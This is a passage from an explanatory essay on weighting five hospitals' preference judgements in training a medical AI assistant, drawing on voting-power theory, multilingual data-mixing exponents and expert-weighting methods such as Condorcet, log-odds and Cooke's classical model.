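Arrhenius answers that a person is affected if the possible outcomes differ for that person, whichever one comes about. If a group would lose 10 units under one policy and nothing under the other, it has 10 units at stake before anyone votes. This removes the circularity, but a group's stake then changes when the options do. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept this and say stakes need to be measured separately for every pair of options.

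Choosing between a firmness of 0.2 and 0.3 may matter little to anyone, but choosing between 0.2 and 0.8 could matter a great deal to patients who tend to do whatever they are told. A consortium that weights hospitals once, by population, ignores such differences. If it recalculated the weights for every choice, whoever drew up the options would also have some control over the weights.

### Do unequal votes insult people?

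The philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny object that unequal votes prevent people from relating to one another as equals. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* replies that people whose votes differ in weight can still relate as moral, epistemic, social and empirical equals, and that unequal weights are sometimes more just.

The objection also applies only to people who are socially related. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *Can Relational Egalitarians Supply Both an Account of Justice and an Account …*, discuss Kolodny's example of hunters who take more than their share of the rabbits and never meet their victims again. The theft is unfair, but Kolodny sees no hierarchy in it because the two sides have no further dealings. Most patients of A and C will never deal with each other either.

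The objection is about the status of people, and population weighting gives every person served the same weight. Even if the objection succeeds, it applies better to weighting by stakes, which would give a cancer patient more weight than someone with a sore knee. A consortium that accepts it could weight institutions by the number of people they serve, without adjusting for how much each person has at stake.

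Tanasoca (2025), in *Proportionality in its place*, considers a way to account for stakes without weighting votes. Before voting, each voter would weigh every person's claims in proportion to how much the decision affects that person. Each hospital's panel would therefore judge what was best for the patients of all five hospitals, and the panels could have equal votes. This would be hard for Hospital E's panel, which may know almost nothing about Hospital C's patients.

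### Angell and Huseby's alternative

Angell and Huseby defend a simpler rule, the Independent Proportionality Criterion. Under this rule, a person's weight in a decision is their share of its total effect on everyone's interests. That weight doesn't depend on how much say they have in other decisions, or on whether giving them more say would promote social justice.

Goodin and Tanasoca (2014) argue in *Double Voting* that everyone should have equal power over the world through voting. Each person would get the same fixed amount of voting power and divide it among the decisions that affect them. Angell and Huseby criticise this proposal by imagining Albert, who votes in France, and Brita, who votes in Sweden. Both fall in love with Australians and acquire a similar interest in Australia's border rules. Because France is more powerful than Sweden, Albert already has more power over the world,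 so his vote in Australia would have to count for less than Brita's. Angell and Huseby find this unfair, because it equalises voting power for its own sake and ignores its purpose, which is to give people control over their own lives.

In a consortium, the fixed amount is more useful for preventing double counting. Someone who lives near Hospital B and goes to Hospital A for treatment might appear in both hospitals' figures. Because both hospitals vote on the same assistant, that person would in effect vote twice. Splitting the person's weight between A and B solves the problem, and Angell and Huseby's rule doesn't forbid it.

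One part of their criticism of Brighouse and Fleurbaey is mistaken. They read Brighouse and Fleurbaey as defining a person's stake as the gap between how well off that person is and how well off the person should be as a matter of justice. On that reading, someone slightly short of a just share would have a larger stake than someone whose whole life depended on the decision. But a person's weight in the theorem comes from the difference between how well off each option would leave them. With the square root as f, someone whom a decision would leave at 81 or 36 has a weight of 3, while someone worse off, whom it would leave at 25 or 26, has a weight of about 0.1.

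A harder part of the objection to answer is that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's weights build in one theory of justice before anyone has voted on it. People disagree about justice, and much of democracy's purpose is to settle such disagreements. In the example with three patients, the square root reversed the result, though none of the patients chose it. Angell and Huseby's own view partly shares this problem, since they also think that autonomy matters more for people who have little of it.

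They also doubt that the weights would have the intended effect. A badly off voter might support a candidate whose policies make that voter worse off, gain weight as a result, and then help re-elect the candidate. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming people vote in their own interests. That assumption is even less safe for hospitals, where someone else usually votes.

### Which people to count

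A consortium that simply counts the people affected still has to decide whom to include. The simplest figure is the catchment population, which is everyone who lives in the area a hospital serves. The "people served" figures in the five-hospital case are counts of this kind. But living near a hospital is only a rough sign that its assistant will affect you. In "Proximity Principle, Adieu", a chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray, 2024), Goodin argues that nearness mattered only because neighbours tended to have more frequent, wide-ranging, deep and certain dealings with each other. Where that is no longer true, he thinks we should look at the dealings themselves.

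For a hospital, that might mean counting all the patients it treats in a year, or only those whose doctors use the assistant. It might also mean counting relatives who care for patients at home, since a recommendation for surgery or physiotherapy can affect them too. Suppose the figures, in thousands, are as follows.

| Hospital | Catchment | Patients treated | Patients whose doctors use the assistant | Patients treated plus family carers |
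|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 240 | 150 | 300 |
| B | 700 | 210 | 60 | 310 |
| C | 1,300 | 200 | 30 | 500 |
| D | 320 | 100 | 40 | 180 |
| E | 180 | 50 | 20 | 110 |
| Weighted average firmness | 0.416 | 0.510 | 0.607 | 0.446 |

Hospital C has the most weight by catchment population, the third most by patients treated, and the fourth most if only patients whose doctors use the assistant count. Hospitals A and B support the principle that the assistant should lean towards recommending one treatment. That principle fails by catchment population, with 40% of the weight, but passes by patients treated, with 56%. It fails again if the consortium adds family carers to the count.

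The number of patients whose doctors use the assistant has the same flaw as data volume, though it looks like the most precise measure of who is affected. It favours hospitals that have money and hospitals whose doctors the assistant already suits. The number of patients treated is probably the best of these figures for a question about firmness, provided the hospitals count people and not visits. It still leaves out people who need care and can't get it. C may have many of them, because it treats only 15% of its catchment while A treats 48%.

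None of these counts measures stakes. If a decision mattered 7.2 times as much to the average person in E's catchment as to the average person in C's, the two hospitals should have equal weight under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle. A large population is good evidence of a large total stake only if average stakes are similar across catchments.

### People who belong to no contributor

Some of the people the assistant affects have no connection with any of the five hospitals. Arrhenius describes a real case of this kind, the Barsebäck nuclear plant on Sweden's south coast. All of Copenhagen lies within 40 kilometres of it. Swedes controlled the choice of site through their parliament, while Danes had hardly any democratic influence over it, even though they would arguably have borne most of the burden of a serious accident.

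Suppose a sixth hospital, which serves 600,000 people, plans to buy the finished assistant but has supplied no judgements. Leaving these people out gives the same weighted average as including them and assuming they agree with it. If they would prefer a firmness of 0.9, including them by population would raise the average from 0.416 to 0.497. The consortium can't know their preference without asking them.

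One option is to reserve a seat for outsiders, with a weight of one sixth in this case, but somebody would have to fill it. For people who can't speak for themselves, such as young children and future generations, Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give the power to whichever trustee is most likely to take correct account of their interests. Most of the sixth hospital's patients can speak for themselves, so a survey would be better than a trustee. Fung and Gray also list weaker forms of influence, such as a right to be heard, or a duty on those in charge to review how their decisions affect others. These would suit people whom the assistant affects only slightly, or whom nobody can count.

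### Whose views does the weight multiply?

Inside the consortium, population weights are based on the number of patients but apply to the judgements of doctors, or perhaps of managers who told the doctors what to look for. If each doctor supplied 50 records, A's came from 240 doctors and C's from 40. Population weights then give each of C's doctors about 16 times as much weight as each of A's, although C's patients have still not given their views. The gap between patients under volume weights ran the other way, in favour of A's.

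Now suppose a survey finds that C's patients want a firmness of 0.6, not the 0.2 their doctors prefer, and that doctors and patients agree everywhere else. Counting every patient equally then gives an average of 0.589. Applying population weights to the doctors' judgements gives 0.416, which is further from that average than the 0.46 produced by equal weights. Raising C's weight on behalf of its patients has therefore moved the assistant away from what they want.

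In general, if dᵢ is the firmness that hospital i's doctors prefer and qᵢ is the firmness its patients prefer, the error from using the doctors' views is

w₁(d₁ − q₁) + w₂(d₂ − q₂) + … + w₅(d₅ − q₅)

Population weights are risky when the gap between what doctors and patients want is large at a populous hospital. If doctors at every hospital wanted the assistant to be 0.2 less firm than their patients did, the error would be 0.2 under any set of weights, because averaging identical gaps doesn't change them. To reduce that error, the consortium would have to change whose judgements it collected.

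Brighouse and Fleurbaey want people to represent themselves whenever they can, and they deny that technical knowledge gives anyone a right to represent other people's interests. This counts against treating doctors as their patients' trustees, even though doctors know more medicine and many know their patients well. When a trustee is needed, Brighouse and Fleurbaey think the right one depends on the question. Parents, for example, may be good judges of a child's short-term interests without being especially good judges of the child's long-term political interests. By the same reasoning, a doctor may be the right person to judge whether a treatment is safe for an unconscious patient but have no special authority on how hard an AI assistant should press a conscious one.

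Managers are less plausible trustees on this question. A manager who worries about lawsuits might want an assistant that only lists the options, and a manager who has to fill operating theatres might want one that recommends surgery. Population weights would multiply either preference by the number of patients.

Asking patients directly would not be very expensive. A random sample of 400 at each hospital, 2,000 people in all, would show to within about 5 percentage points what share of each hospital's patients prefer the firm reply. C wouldn't need a bigger sample than E, despite having seven times the population. It would be harder to reach patients who are very ill, don't speak the main language or rarely answer surveys, and they may have the most at stake.

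Without such evidence, population weighting rewards institutions for claiming to speak for people they have never asked. If a national health insurer with 9 million members joined the five hospitals and submitted the views of a twelve-person committee, those views would get 75% of the weight.

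## Turning populations into weights: proportional, square-root or equal

Suppose each of the five hospitals asks its patients and votes for what most of them want, and the consortium agrees that all 3 million people matter equally. Researchers who study councils of countries have defended weights proportional to population, weights proportional to the square root of population, and equal weights. Hospital C serves 7.2 times as many people as Hospital E, so these rules would give C 7.2 times E's weight, 2.7 times E's weight, or the same weight.

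| Weights | A | B | C | D | E | Weighted average | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.167 | 0.233 | 0.433 | 0.107 | 0.060 | 0.416 | 0.3 |
| Square-root | 0.192 | 0.228 | 0.310 | 0.154 | 0.115 | 0.445 | 0.4 |
| Equal | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.46 | 0.4 |

The disagreement is mostly about how people's opinions are related to one another.

### Penrose's square-root law

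Lionel Penrose, who devised the measure of voting power used earlier, took up this question in 1946 with the new United Nations in mind. He wanted every person to have the same chance of deciding the outcome. A patient decides the outcome only if their vote changes their hospital's vote and the hospital's vote changes the consortium's decision, so the patient's chance is the product of the probabilities of these two events.

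Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2018), in *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule*, give a short derivation of the chance of tipping the hospital. Take a hospital with n = 2k + 1 patients, each of whom says yes or no independently and with even odds. One patient tips the hospital if the other 2k split evenly. The probability of that is

(2k)! / (k! × k! × 2^(2k)) ≈ √(2/(πn))

where the approximation comes from Stirling's formula for large factorials. For five patients the exact answer is 0.375 and the approximation gives 0.357. A patient at Hospital E has about 1 chance in 530 of tipping the hospital, and a patient at Hospital C about 1 in 1,430. C has 7.2 times as many patients, but each one's chance is only 2.7 times smaller. To make up for that, C needs 2.7 times E's voting power. In general, an institution's voting power should be proportional to √n.

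The law is about voting power, and turning it into weights takes another step. Simulations in *L S Penrose's limit theorem* (2005) supported the idea that power, on Penrose's measure, comes to match weight in large bodies if the threshold is 50%, but not at other thresholds. Five members are too few for a close match. Square-root weights give C a voting power of 0.625, A and B 0.375 each, and D and E 0.125 each, so E is no longer powerless but C still has five times its power.

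The derivation assumes bloc voting, so a hospital casts its whole weight with its majority even if its patients split 51–49. It also assumes that two patients of the same hospital are no more likely to agree than two patients of different hospitals. Kurz and colleagues point out that if people were interchangeable in this way, nobody should object to redrawing the boundaries so that every institution served the same number of people, and unequal weights would then be unnecessary.

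### Weighting by the expected surplus

In *On the Weights of Nations*, Barberà and Jackson (2006) look for the weights that produce the greatest total benefit, even if some people end up with more influence than others. If a hospital votes yes when 62% of its patients favour yes and 38% favour no, the surplus of supporters is 24% of its patients. When people have similar amounts to gain or lose, a hospital's best weight is the surplus we should expect, given how it voted. The proof assumes that opinions in different institutions are independent, but opinions within an institution can be similar to any degree.

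Their example has three countries with populations of 1, 1 and 3. Each person is equally likely to favour either option, independently of the others, and gets 1 if their preferred option wins and −1 if it loses. The surplus in a one-person country is always 1. In the three-person country, everyone agrees a quarter of the time, which gives a surplus of 3. Otherwise they split 2–1, which gives a surplus of 1. The expected surplus is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5, so the efficient weights are 1, 1 and 1.5.

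Any two of these countries have a majority, so the rule amounts to one vote each. Each country is on the winning side three quarters of the time and on the losing side one quarter. It therefore collects half its expected surplus on balance, and the total is half of 1 + 1 + 1.5, or 1.75. With weights of 1, 1 and 3, the large country decides everything. Its people collect the full 1.5, and the other two get nothing on average, because the result matches their wishes only by luck. The total is 1.5. (A direct vote among all five people would yield 1.875, so any vote through representatives loses something.)

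Efficient weights can treat people very unequally. If the large country grows to seven people, its weight rises to 2.19, against 1 for each of the others, and it decides every vote. Barberà and Jackson acknowledge that maximising total benefit is a different aim from distributing it equally.

Under their rule, the health insurer whose committee spoke for 9 million members gets zero weight if the committee's vote carries no information about what those members want, because the expected surplus is then zero.

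The rule also separates the weights from the threshold. If people who oppose a change would lose twice as much from it as its supporters would gain, the best threshold is two thirds of the total weight, and the weights stay in the same proportions. A consortium can therefore debate how cautious to be without reopening the question of how much each hospital counts.

### Blocks of like-minded people

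To get from surpluses to population figures, Barberà and Jackson divide each institution's people into equal blocks. People in the same block always agree, and different blocks are independent. With N blocks of p people each, the expected surplus is

p × 2^(1−N) × Σ (2x − N) × N!/(x!(N − x)!)

where x is the number of blocks on the majority side and the sum runs over every x above N/2.

If blocks are the same size everywhere, a larger hospital has more of them, and its weight grows roughly with the square root of the number of blocks. With blocks of 20,000 people, for example, C would have 65 blocks and E would have nine. Their weights would be 0.31 and 0.12, almost exactly the square-root weights, even though all 20,000 people in each block agree perfectly.

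If every hospital has the same number of blocks, larger hospitals have larger blocks, and the weights are proportional to population. This would be true if the blocks were groups such as the elderly or the chronically ill, and every hospital served all of them.

Barberà and Jackson found both patterns in proposals for the EU. Weights from blocks of a million people explained 96% of the variation in the 2000 Nice Treaty's voting weights, while population explained 81%. Under a 2003 draft constitution, weights would have been proportional to population. Barberà and Jackson suspect the truth is in between, since Luxembourg surely has more than one block but fewer than the largest countries.

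Kirsch (2007), in *On Penrose's Square-root Law and Beyond*, instead looks for the weights that bring the council's vote as close as possible to a vote of the whole population. The best weight for each state is again its expected margin. If a common belief sways the voters in every state equally strongly, the weights should be proportional to population. If such beliefs are weaker in larger states, the best weight can be the population raised to any power from one half to one. Kirsch also considers voters who tend to copy the majority. Square-root weights are still best when the copying is weak, but proportional weights are best once it passes a certain strength. *Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure* (2025) develops ways to estimate that strength from voting data and calculate the weights from it.

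### Evidence from elections

The assumption of independent voting can be checked, because it implies that large electorates should almost never produce lopsided results. If C's 1.3 million patients each voted by an independent coin flip, the typical surplus would be about 910 people, a split of 50.04% to 49.96%.

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this on real elections. If voters were independent, the percentage margin would fall as n^−0.5. In state votes for US president from 1960 to 2000, it fell as n^−0.16. It also fell much more slowly than the theory implies in elections to US state legislatures and Congress and in European national elections. They estimate that, overall, a voter's chance of tipping the result falls roughly as n^−0.9, which is much closer to 1/n than to 1/√n.

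Gelman and colleagues attribute this to local, regional and national swings in opinion. To test that explanation, they removed the swings by shifting each presidential election so that the national vote was tied, then assigning congressional districts to states at random. In these shuffled states, the margin fell as n^−0.494, almost exactly as Penrose's assumptions require. Penrose's mathematics therefore holds, but real states are not random collections of districts. Gelman and colleagues conclude that proportional weights are "basically fair". Taken literally, their estimate supports weights of n^0.9, which would give the five hospitals an average of 0.423 and a median of 0.3, almost the same as population weights would.

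These were elections with parties and campaigns, and patients' views about an assistant may be less likely to swing together. If the consortium doesn't know whether to assume that patients' views are independent, it can compare the consequences of each wrong assumption. A hospital's chance of winning a vote minus its chance of losing equals its voting power, so multiplying each hospital's expected surplus by its voting power and adding the results gives the average number of people who agree with the outcome minus the number who disagree.

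| Weights | Patients' opinions independent | Patients at each hospital split 60–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Data volume | 564 | 100,000 |
| Equal | 1,099 | 225,000 |
| Square-root | 1,129 | 265,000 |
| Population | 1,103 | 271,000 |

In the 60–40 case, each hospital's majority is equally likely to be on either side, regardless of the others. If opinions are independent, square-root weights do best, but they beat population weights by only 26 people out of 3 million. If patients at the same hospital resemble each other, population weights win by 6,000. Equal weights do much worse, and volume weights are worst in both columns. A consortium that wants the greatest total benefit and isn't sure about independence should assume resemblance and use population weights, because wrongly assuming independence would lose far more benefit than wrongly assuming resemblance.

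### Choices along a scale

A model's firmness can take any value in a range, unlike a yes-or-no vote. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015) study such choices in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*. Each institution adopts the median of its people's preferred settings, and the group adopts the weighted median of the institutions.

The aim is to give each person equal influence. A person determines the result when they are the median member of their institution and that institution's median is the weighted median across institutions. In an institution of n people, each person has a 1/n chance of being its median, so the institution's chance of being the weighted median has to be proportional to n.

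That chance depends on the institution's weight and on how often its position is near the middle. They prove that, when there are many institutions, it is proportional to

wᵢ × fᵢ(M)

where M is the median position expected for every institution and fᵢ(M) is the probability density of institution i's position there. If individual preferences are independent, larger groups have steadier medians. The standard deviation of the median shrinks as 1/√n, so the density at the middle grows as √n. An institution four times as large is in the middle twice as often. Weights proportional to √n supply the rest, since √n × √n = n.

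Now suppose the people in each institution share a leaning, which varies between institutions with variance u, while individuals vary around it with variance v. If both are normally distributed, the variance of the institution's median is about

πv/(2n) + u

The πv/(2n) term is tiny for populations in the hundreds of thousands. Unless u is even smaller, a large institution's position varies as much as a small one's and is no more likely to fall near the middle. Weights then have to be proportional to n. In simulations with the populations of US states and EU countries, a u of less than a hundred-thousandth of v made the best weights nearly proportional. Kurz and colleagues call the assumption of independence "knife-edge".

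The five hospitals are far from that extreme. If their patients' preferred settings had a standard deviation of 0.25 and no shared leaning, chance would move E's median by about 0.0007 and C's by about 0.0003, but the hospitals' settings range from 0.2 to 0.8. Those settings come from doctors, but even with only 20 doctors at a hospital, chance would account for a standard deviation of only about 0.07. A range as wide as 0.2 to 0.8 is evidence that people within each hospital resemble each other.

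But the theorem is about large numbers of institutions, and five is a small number. Kurz and colleagues (2018) show that when people within institutions resemble each other, an institution's chance of being the weighted median approaches its Shapley value. This value is the share of all possible orderings of the institutions along the scale in which that institution is the weighted median. For each person to have equal influence, an institution's Shapley value, rather than its weight, must be proportional to its population.

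| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 0.167 | 0.233 | 0.433 | 0.107 | 0.060 |
| Shapley value, population weights | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0 |
| Shapley value, square-root weights | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.400 | 0.067 | 0.067 |

Square-root weights happen to get closer to the target overall for these five sizes, even though the reason for using them no longer applies. In a small consortium, influence rises in jumps as the weights change, so it is better to calculate the influence than to rely on any formula for the weights.

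### When winning matters less each time

Politicians often favour a compromise in which larger members get more weight in total but less per person. The EU calls this degressive proportionality. Square-root weights are one example, but the usual argument for them fails if people within an institution resemble each other.

Koriyama, Laslier and colleagues (2012), in *Optimal Apportionment*, offer a defence that doesn't need independence. They consider a long series of decisions and assume that getting your way matters less the more often you already get it. The best weight for an institution is then

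n × ψ′(p)

where p is how often decisions match the wishes of its people, ψ(p) is the benefit each of them gets from that, and ψ′(p) is the extra benefit of a slightly higher p. Larger institutions win more often, so ψ′(p) is lower for them, and their weight rises more slowly than their population.

Suppose B and C are the only members and disagree on half of all questions. With population weights, C wins every disagreement, so its patients always get their way and B's patients get theirs half the time. Let p be the share of questions on which a patient gets their way. If each patient's benefit follows the logarithm of p, total benefit is highest when B decides 5% of the disagreements. If benefit levels off faster, as −1/p does, B should decide 27%. If every win adds the same benefit, B should decide none.

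Proportional weights are therefore best in the limiting case where each additional win is worth as much as the last. At the other limit, the consortium cares only about whoever gets their way least often, and equal weights are best. Koriyama and colleagues show that this holds for institutions of any size.

Realistic cases in between depart only modestly from proportionality. With logarithmic benefit, their model gives Malta about 1.4 times as many seats per person in the European Parliament as Germany, while the allocation under the Lisbon Treaty gives it roughly 13 times as many. For the five hospitals, logarithmic benefit is just enough to make square-root weights slightly better than population weights.

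The argument works only for a series of decisions. If a consortium votes on dozens of principles, a hospital that has lost twenty votes has a fair claim to some of the next twenty. If the consortium sets the assistant's firmness once, no later votes can offset a loss. Even across many votes, winning often on tone does little to make up for losing on the one question that affects a hospital's patients most.

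### Averages need no correction

All of these departures from proportionality concern votes or medians. Averaging is simpler. If mᵢ is the average setting that hospital i's patients prefer, then

(n₁m₁ + n₂m₂ + … + n₅m₅) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n₅)

is the average over all 3 million patients. This is true however much the patients of one hospital resemble each other, because it is the same sum with the terms grouped by hospital.

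The square-root law corrects for bloc voting, which hides how one-sided opinion is within a hospital. An average keeps that information, so it doesn't need the correction. If each hospital's preferred setting were the average of its patients' preferred settings, the right pooled setting would be 0.416. Square-root weights would produce 0.445 and give each patient at E 2.7 times the influence of a patient at C without justification.

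The right weights therefore depend on how the hospitals report their judgements. When they compare the same two replies and the records keep the split of answers within each hospital, reward-model training behaves like an average, and population weights are right if everyone is to count equally. If each hospital first reduces its patients' answers to a majority label, it casts a bloc vote. Hospitals could avoid this in written ballots too, by dividing their weight between yes and no in proportion to their patients' views. A hospital can shift an average in its favour by exaggerating, as the earlier example showed, so the consortium would want to run the survey itself rather than rely on the hospitals' reports.

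### The same formula in multilingual training

Developers already use weights between proportional and equal when they train one model on many languages. *Dolphin-CN-Dialect* (2026), which describes a speech model for Chinese dialects, gives the usual formula for the share of training examples drawn from dataset i:

pᵢ = nᵢ^α / (n₁^α + n₂^α + …)

An exponent α of 1 gives proportional shares, 0 gives equal shares and 0.5 gives square-root shares. The model would learn mostly standard Mandarin and rarely encounter the smaller dialects with proportional shares, while with equal shares it would see tiny datasets so often that it might memorise them. Many developers write the exponent as 1/τ and call τ the temperature, as in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025).

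Recent multilingual models use widely different exponents. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used 0.3 for models covering up to 200 languages, following earlier multilingual models. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) used a temperature of 1.21, equivalent to an exponent of about 0.83, for eleven languages of Southeast Asia, including English. This reduced English's share of the text only from 94.3% to 89.7%, a figure chosen to match Meta's Llama 2. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) tried exponents of about 0.7 and 0.3. The lower exponent made predictions worse in the languages with the most data and better in the others. The developers dropped the method because they cared more about the large languages.

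The formula resembles the voting rules, but n here is an amount of text. The exponent is a compromise between what different languages gain and lose, and nobody derives it from a principle about how much speakers should count. An exponent of 0.3 applied to the hospitals' preference records would cut A's weight from 0.60 to 0.31 and give C 0.18, far below its share of the population.

Languages also compete for model capacity, which developers can expand. Dag and colleagues measured how much a model's predictions in 12 languages deteriorated when it had to learn 200. Predictions deteriorated 83% less in models with 32 expert subnetworks, only one of which processes each word fragment at a given layer, than in models without them. Extra capacity helps a model learn Thai without forgetting French, but it can't make one assistant both firm and cautious with the same patient. Even for languages,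 a good average hid losses, since many of the original languages were still worse off than before when their average had recovered.

### Which facts about opinion matter

If the hospitals can report averages or split votes, counting people equally gives population weights, and the consortium doesn't need to know how people's opinions are related. If the hospitals have to vote as blocs, it needs to know how one-sided opinion is within each one. A slight majority is hard to rule out with a survey. A sample of 400 patients can't distinguish an even split from 51–49, yet at C a 51–49 split means 26,000 more people on one side, nearly 30 times the difference chance would produce. A survey that finds no clear majority at any hospital is therefore not evidence for the square-root law.

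Agreement between hospitals also matters, because every formula for bloc votes here treats the hospitals as independent. Barberà and Jackson note that without this assumption the best rule may not be a set of fixed weights. Koriyama and colleagues suggest treating institutions that always agree as one large institution. If the patients of C and D always wanted the same thing, the two hospitals would count as a single member serving 1.62 million people. That is more than half the total, so under population weights this member would win every vote. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the consortium minds the same people losing each time. Koriyama and colleagues represent that concern with ψ, which no survey of opinions about firmness can measure.

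## Weighting by expertise

Some of the hospitals' judgements are about facts, such as whether two drugs interact dangerously. The answer doesn't depend on how many people a hospital serves or what its patients prefer. Expertise weighting gives more weight to contributors whose judgement is more reliable, and there is a proof that it works for questions like this.

### Questions with a right answer

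The mathematics begins with the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two answers that are equally likely to be right. Each voter is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. If p is above one half, the accuracy of a majority vote rises toward 100% as the number of voters grows. With p at 0.6, five voters reach 68% and 101 voters reach about 98%. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less accurate.

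This version assumes that all voters are equally accurate. For voters who differ, Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that the best rule is a weighted majority vote with the weights

wᵢ = log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

Shapley and Grofman (1984) present the same result in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*. The expertise weights in the five-hospital case are the values from this formula, scaled to sum to one.

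The proof is short. Suppose A and B vote yes, and C, D and E vote no. If yes is right, the probability of this pattern is p_A × p_B × (1 − p_C) × (1 − p_D) × (1 − p_E). If no is right, each p changes places with its 1 − p. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the odds in favour of yes:

(4 × 2.33) / (2.33 × 1.5 × 1.5) ≈ 1.8

Each number here is one hospital's p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so yes is more likely whenever the yes voters' log-odds add up to more than the no voters'. No rule can do better than always choosing the more likely answer. Here that answer is yes, although an equal vote would have resulted in no. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, describe the result as a simple consequence of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard theorem about choosing between two hypotheses.

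Before scaling, a contributor's weight depends only on its own accuracy. A hospital that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is right 40% of the time gets a negative weight, because its vote is evidence for the opposite answer.

The table shows how often each scheme gives the right answer when the hospitals' mistakes are independent, and when B and C always give the same answer.

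| Rule | Independent mistakes | B and C always agree |
|---|---|---|
| Data volume (A decides alone) | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Population | 78.4% | 70.0% |
| Equal | 81.3% | 76.4% |
| Log-odds | 83.6% | 76.4% |

If mistakes are independent, log-odds weights are 2.4 percentage points more accurate than equal weights. The two rules give different results only when A and either B or C disagree with the other three. The gain can be larger in a more uneven group. Shapley and Grofman give an example in which two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. The best member alone gets 90% right and an equal majority gets 87.7%. A weighted majority, in which the weaker three decide the result only when the stronger two disagree, gets 92.7%.

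Sometimes the best rule is to let one member decide. In the hospital case, A should decide alone if its accuracy rises above about 92.5%, because its log-odds would then exceed the sum of the other four members' log-odds.

### When hospitals make the same mistakes

The last column of the table covers the case where B and C rely on the same guideline and therefore always agree. Log-odds weights then count the guideline twice, so their accuracy falls to 76.4%, the same as with equal weights and lower than following A alone.

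Shapley and Grofman recommend grouping voters whose errors are correlated, finding the best rule within each group and then weighting each group as a single voter. If the consortium treats B and C as one hospital with an accuracy of 0.7, the weighted vote is right 81.2% of the time. This recovers most of the loss, but only if the developers know about the shared guideline.

For numerical estimates, *Why Are Experts Correlated?* reports a formula for how many independent experts a group is worth. If J experts are equally precise and each pair's errors have correlation r, the number is

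J / (1 + (J − 1)r)

Five hospitals whose errors have a correlation (r) of 0.25 are worth 2.5 independent ones. Adding more hospitals can't raise that number above 1/r, which is 4 here. Doctors who went to the same medical schools or consult the same AI model could easily have errors this similar.

### Cooke's classical model

Experts often have to estimate quantities nobody has measured, such as how much an ice sheet will melt. In 1988 Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed what is now called the classical model, a way to weight experts' estimates. Analysts mix the questions they care about with calibration questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the analysts know or will find out. Experts give ranges of plausible values instead of single numbers.

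*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) explains the two scores that determine the weights. Statistical accuracy measures whether the truth falls inside an expert's ranges as often as the expert said it would. If someone gives ten ranges with 90% confidence and the truth lies outside seven of them, they are almost certainly overconfident. The information score is higher when the ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff get zero weight.

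They compared these performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions each. Performance weights did better in all but one study when tested on the same questions used to set them. Because that test is too easy, they also set the weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights then did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least this lopsided would be 0.001.

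The advantage fell sharply in the harder test, with the average ratio of the combined scores dropping from 3.36 on the same questions to 1.44 on new ones. The remaining advantage came entirely from narrower ranges, which made the performance-weighted estimates about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones. Their statistical accuracy was only about three quarters as high, so a consortium that wanted cautious error bars might reasonably prefer equal weights.

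Earlier tests were less favourable to performance weights. Robert Clemen found that they beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and Lin and Cheng later found no significant difference across 40 studies. Both analyses removed one calibration question at a time and predicted it using weights based on the remaining questions. Colson and Cooke object that this method is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it 20%, and the coin has landed heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, but removing one tail gives the expert who favours heads four times the other's weight, and the combined forecast then gives the removed tail a probability of only 32%. The objection is sound, though Cooke is defending his own method.

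Performance weights work best when some experts are much better than others. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* found that fewer than a third of the individuals in these 33 studies were statistically accurate. Performance weights had a larger advantage in studies where the best expert passed the usual test of statistical accuracy. The five hospitals, whose accuracies range from 0.6 to 0.8, have less to gain from performance weights.

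### Too few test questions

The calculations above treat the hospitals' accuracies as known, but the consortium has to estimate them, and short tests are unreliable. If each hospital answers ten questions, Hospital D has a 22% chance of scoring at least as well as Hospital A, although A is much more accurate. A also has an 11% chance of answering all ten correctly. Its estimated accuracy would then be 100% and its log-odds infinite, so A would decide every vote. The group would be right 80% of the time, less often than with equal weights.

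Colson and Cooke found similar instability in real panels. Removing a single calibration question could change an expert's statistical accuracy by a factor of three or more, and the weights stabilized only when the analysts used about 70% of the questions to set them.

A consortium can reduce the problem by asking more questions. With 100 each, the chance that D matches or beats A falls to about 0.1%. It can also pull extreme estimates towards the average or limit how large a weight can get. If it can ask only ten questions, it should probably use equal weights, because perfect log-odds weights would gain it at most 2.4 points.

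### Are there experts about values?

All of this evidence is about questions with checkable answers. In the first section, the expertise weights raised the average firmness from 0.46 to 0.53 because Hospital A scored well on cases with an agreed answer. Its scores show that it is good at such cases, but they aren't evidence that 0.8 is the right firmness. For that we would need a reason to think some contributors are better judges of values.

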